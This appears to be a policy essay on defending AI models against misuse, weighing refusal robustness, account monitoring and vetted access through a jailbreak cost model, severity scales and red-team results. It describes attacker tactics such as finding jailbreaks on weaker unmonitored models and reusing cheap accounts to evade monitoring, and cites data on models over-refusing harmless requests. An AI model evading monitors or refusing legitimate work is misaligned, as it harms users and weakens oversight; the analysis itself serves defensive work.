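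Even with such figures, a rise in reports might only mean that reporting had become easier, and a fall might mean that researchers had given up or were selling their findings instead. A developer can check by paying for the same number of expert hours every quarter and counting the flaws they find.

Slow repairs don't necessarily mean that defenders have lost. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A developer can find out which view fits its system by counting how many recent repairs required retraining only a classifier and how many required retraining the model. If most required retraining only a classifier and still took weeks, more staff would probably help more than a new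 kind of defence.

### False refusals and hidden intent

A rise in false refusals is a warning sign only if attacks still succeed as often as before. OpenAI's Astra refused more harmless biology requests than its predecessor, but it also refused more harmful ones, so OpenAI may have chosen a more cautious setting. Anthropic did this openly with Fable 5's protections against hacking, which block some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin wider than it was for earlier models.

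Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that covers both sides of this balance, including whether refusals hold under common attacks. *FORTRESS* (2025), which tests safeguards on national security subjects, also assesses robustness and usefulness together. A developer needs the two rates separately to detect this signal, because a combined score can stay level while the model gets safer and less useful.

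A rise in false refusals may also be due to one particular defence. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared 11 defences and found that several very cautious ones often refused safe requests, while others did so only with some models. A developer who sees such a rise should therefore try a different defence before concluding that refusals in general have reached their limit.

A crude classifier can make intent seem harder to judge than it is. In the study of American students defending computer systems, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of requests with the same meaning that didn't use such words. A model that reacts to vocabulary can improve considerably without information about who is asking.

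To find the limit of what a classifier can do, a developer could mix requests from accounts it has banned for hacking with similar requests from vetted customers, hide the names and ask security specialists to sort them. If the specialists do much better than the classifier, the classifier has room to improve. If they do no better than chance, more training won't help. The test would probably make the requests look easier to sort than they are, because the banned accounts are the ones that were easiest to catch.

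Anthropic already treats the text of some cybersecurity requests as insufficient for judging whether they are harmful. Its "high-risk dual use" category includes penetration testing and writing exploits, which are legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing the work and with what permission. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

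### Shared jailbreaks, better attackers and larger harms

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, an attacker can search for it on the model with the weakest monitoring. To measure this risk, testers should count distinct weaknesses rather than individual prompts. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied from public sources to work less well, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, but the underlying idea often works in a new form. One reusable idea could affect every major model and do more harm than an alarming number of old prompts on the black market.

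Transfer also helps defenders, since companies with the same weakness can share a fix. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to exchange such information. However, the confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether researchers may warn a second company themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak if there is no well-paid legitimate channel.

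To measure the effect of general AI progress, a developer can keep a copy of last year's safeguards and attack them with last year's best model and with this year's. If the newer model does better, progress alone has helped attackers. But almost any defence will seem bound to fail this test, because it isn't updated. The developer should also use this year's best model to attack its current safeguards, which it built with current models. CAPTCHA puzzles would have done badly in both tests. For refusals, the second test matters more.

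The harm from one successful attack can also grow faster than a developer's ability to test for it. By the rule of thumb behind FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum, a developer that sees 300,000 independent attempts fail can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about one in 100,000. If attackers make a million attempts a year, it should still expect up to ten successes. If each does $10,000 of harm, the total is $100,000, which a developer might accept, but at $1 billion each the total is $10 billion. Lowering the limit to one expected success a year would take ten times as many tests. These figures hold only if real attacks resemble the test attacks, and a skilled attacker will look for one that doesn't.

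The harm from each jailbreak can also fall. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, such a jailbreak would have given attackers something very valuable. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would add nothing. A developer should therefore compare a jailbroken model with the tools attackers already have, and repeat the comparison as those tools improve.

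### What a jailbreak costs an attacker

A simple model helps to compare spending on robustness with spending on monitoring. The numbers are illustrative. The expected cost of finding a jailbreak is

cost = (c + d × a) / p

where c is the cost of one try, d the chance that a try costs the attacker their account, a the cost of replacing the account, and p the chance that a try succeeds.

| Situation | c | d | a | p | Expected cost |
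| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust model, no monitoring | $0.10 | 0 | $50 | 1/3,000 | $300 |
| Robust model, monitoring | $0.10 | 5% | $50 | 1/3,000 | $7,800 |
| Robust model, monitoring, cheap resold accounts | $0.10 | 5% | $2 | 1/3,000 | $600 |
| No robustness, monitoring | $0.10 | 5% | $50 | 1 | $2.60 |

Monitoring raises the attacker's cost 26 times here, from 10 cents to $2.60 per try. That adds $7,500 to the cost of a jailbreak that takes 3,000 tries to find, but only $2.50 when every try succeeds. Monitoring therefore multiplies the value of robustness but can't replace it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concludes that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse.

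A developer can also use the model to decide what to fund. Halving p raises the cost from $7,800 to $15,600, and doubling d raises it to $15,300, so the two improvements are worth nearly the same. If another year of classifier research would barely lower p but a few more investigators would double d, the developer should hire the investigators. But if resellers have cut the price of an account to $2, doubling d raises the cost only from $600 to $900, and the developer should first make accounts harder to replace.

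The formula assumes that tries are independent, that p and d stay constant, and that an attacker can replace a lost account at once. It ignores wages and any penalty other than losing the account, such as the risk of arrest. In practice, an attacker who learns from failures raises p over time, and a developer that links the attacker's accounts can raise d.

An attacker can avoid most of the monitoring by searching for jailbreaks on another model. Suppose that on a weaker, unmonitored model, one try in 100 finds a jailbreak, and that one in ten of those jailbreaks also works on the monitored model. At 10 cents a try, finding ten jailbreaks costs $100, and testing them on the monitored model costs $26. The total is $126 instead of $7,800, so a high rate of transfer can cancel the benefit of monitoring the search. The developer can still monitor what the attacker does with the jailbreak.

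The faster a developer fixes a jailbreak, the more each use costs the attacker. If the attacker spends $7,800 finding a jailbreak and uses it 1,000 times before the developer fixes it, the search costs $7.80 per use. If the developer fixes it after ten uses, the search costs $780 per use. Each further use also adds about $2.60 because it puts the account at risk. A spammer would care about these costs per use, but someone who needs a single exploit would pay the whole $7,800 for it.

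Gray Swan publishes the measured chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons from each of 54 AI models. This is a counterpart to p. If p were 1.4%, Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, the monitored cost in our cost model would be only about $190. But a success in Gray Swan's test isn't necessarily a reusable jailbreak, and the test uses attacks from public competitions, so a real attacker would first have to do the work that the contestants did.

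Restricted access also raises the price of an attacker's first account. The formula leaves out that price, which hardly matters when the account costs $50 and the search costs thousands. But if an attacker needs a $20,000 false identity to pass vetting, they have to pay for it even when p = 1 and the model refuses nothing. Vetting can therefore protect a capability after refusals have failed completely, as long as identities that pass it stay expensive.

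### Slow harm and single grave successes

Monitoring works best when harm builds up over time and the developer can stop it partway. If misuse takes h days to complete and the developer closes the account after b days, it prevents a share of the harm equal to

1 − b/h

assuming that b is less than h and that harm builds evenly. If someone needs 30 days to copy a model by collecting its answers and loses the account after three, the developer prevents 90% of the harm. If someone needs one hour to get a working exploit, a ban on the third day prevents nothing.

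When new jailbreaks appear faster than developers can fix them, better monitoring is the natural response for harms that build slowly, such as bulk fraud. Monitoring limits how much an attacker can do with each jailbreak, even if the developer never catches up. It is also the natural response to these harms when AI progress favours attackers.

When a single successful attack could cause grave or irreversible harm, and tests can't rule one out, the developer should restrict access before release. The sale of jailbreaks also strengthens the case for restriction, because a buyer may need only a few tries, which gives a monitor little to detect.

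When a request doesn't reveal the user's intent, that can justify either monitoring or restricted access. Monitoring can detect a series of requests that look ordinary individually but suspicious together. Restricted access is needed when a single answer could contain a finished exploit, because the developer has to know who the user is before the model answers. Rising false refusals also favour vetted access for the professionals whose legitimate requests are being refused.

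Ambiguous text can cause the same trouble for monitors as it does for refusals. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful conversations and on matched copies in which the model refused. With few exceptions, monitors that looked for harmful actions flagged 15–57% of the copies in which the model refused at the first sign of harm, against a target of 10%. They raised all these flags before the conversation contained any labelled evidence of harm. Some of these users might deserve a closer look, but a developer that banned them automatically would be acting on suspicion alone. A developer that switches to monitoring because its classifier can't determine intent should check that the monitor uses other evidence, such as the account's history.

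### What existing proposals trigger

Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish have triggers based on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and nine include conditions for halting a release if such capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly describes how developers test a model for hacking ability and add safeguards once it crosses a threshold.

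A developer can use a capability trigger to decide when it needs strong safeguards, but not to detect when those safeguards have stopped working. The promise to halt a release is more useful for this, because it depends on whether the safeguards are adequate. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found little that an outsider could check. Anthropic's standard listed monitoring, rapid repair and trusted users as broad aims without measurable procedures, and OpenAI's framework gave only examples of possible safeguards.

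GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily attackers can get past their safeguards, how well the model performs when attackers succeed, and how often it refuses harmless requests. Developers would report this for each major form of access, since a public chatbot and a service for vetted biologists may use the same model with different protections. They would also state how their requirements rise as the model becomes more helpful to someone making a biological weapon, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings.

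These reports would supply most of the data for two signals, rising false refusals and a falling cost to break the safeguards. GovAI also recommends vetted access for researchers, with extra oversight if developers relax the model's restrictions. It outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine the results, but its summary of the recommendations doesn't name a result that should make a developer change its main defence. One obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to compare whole sets of safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend an ideal combination because measuring resistance to new attacks was still a research problem.

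In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, and reports that it considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily attackers can deploy it. Anthropic had already published a draft 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks used in hacking, after Fable 5 returned to public use. The draft adds up scores for the attacker's gain, the range of tasks, the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. If the attacker gains nothing, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

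Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that severity scores for jailbreaks help organisations set priorities when they can't solve a problem completely. But a severity score alone isn't a reason to switch to monitoring or restricted access, because a critical jailbreak that a developer fixes in an hour may matter less than a series of moderate ones that it can't fix. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term remedy. If several such jailbreaks appeared in one field, the developer would have good evidence that repairs there were falling behind.

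Failing FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is a reason to do more work on robustness. A model fails if known or easily found jailbreaks of the kinds in the standard can reliably get it to help with weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the standard is based on defences that other developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services. Timm and colleagues label an estimated cost to break below $500 as weak and above $5,000 as strong. A weak result is a poor reason to give up on refusals, because competitors have shown that a developer can do better.

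Without an agreed trigger, people have to decide under pressure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that when officials began to doubt Fable 5's safeguards, they improvised and raised their concerns informally. It calls the earlier limited release of Mythos an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company's decision to act responsibly.

A developer could commit in advance to a rule for restricting access. For example, if outside experts find a universal jailbreak for hacking in under 20 hours, and do so in two consecutive quarterly tests, the developer would offer exploit writing only to vetted customers until the model passes a later test. The 20-hour threshold is debatable, but publishing the rule would let outsiders see whether the developer had kept it. Requiring two failures reduces the risk of reacting to one lucky attacker, though one failure should be enough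 for the gravest harms.

### Giving up too early

A developer that gave up on refusals in early 2025 would have missed a large improvement in safeguards. Giving up might have seemed reasonable then, because researchers had been breaking most image defences for a decade and jailbreaks took little effort. That May, Anthropic introduced its new classifiers with Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI deployed layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent. A year later, FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in either company's flagship model. Skilled, adaptive attackers could still break such models, but the safeguards had become much better at stopping everyone else.

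Before switching to monitoring or restricted access, a developer should compare its safeguards with those of the best-defended competitor that has a similar rate of false refusals. If the competitor's model costs $14,000 to break and the developer's costs $200, the developer probably has an engineering problem with a known solution. The case for switching is much stronger when the whole industry is spending more on safeguards and no company's models are getting harder to break.

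Even weak refusals stop most people who simply ask for harmful help. Timm and colleagues put 360 harmful requests to each of four models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5, the cheapest to break, gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. If a developer removed refusals, its monitors would have to deal with all the casual misuse that refusals now prevent, and serious attackers would be harder to find among the extra cases.

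A developer that has switched also needs to know when to put money back into robustness. One reason would be a fall in the price of replacement accounts, which lets banned users return cheaply. Another would be a series of cases in which investigators closed the account only after the user had got what they wanted. If reviewers can't keep up with false alarms, or thieves keep taking over vetted accounts, monitoring or restricted access isn't working well enough to be the main barrier.

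Better technology can also change the decision, because a defence that seemed too expensive one year may be affordable the next. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, became affordable after it redesigned them. A developer will notice such a change only if it keeps testing new defences and rerunning the same attacks. It should also keep some of the people who know how to build defences, since the best safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year to develop.
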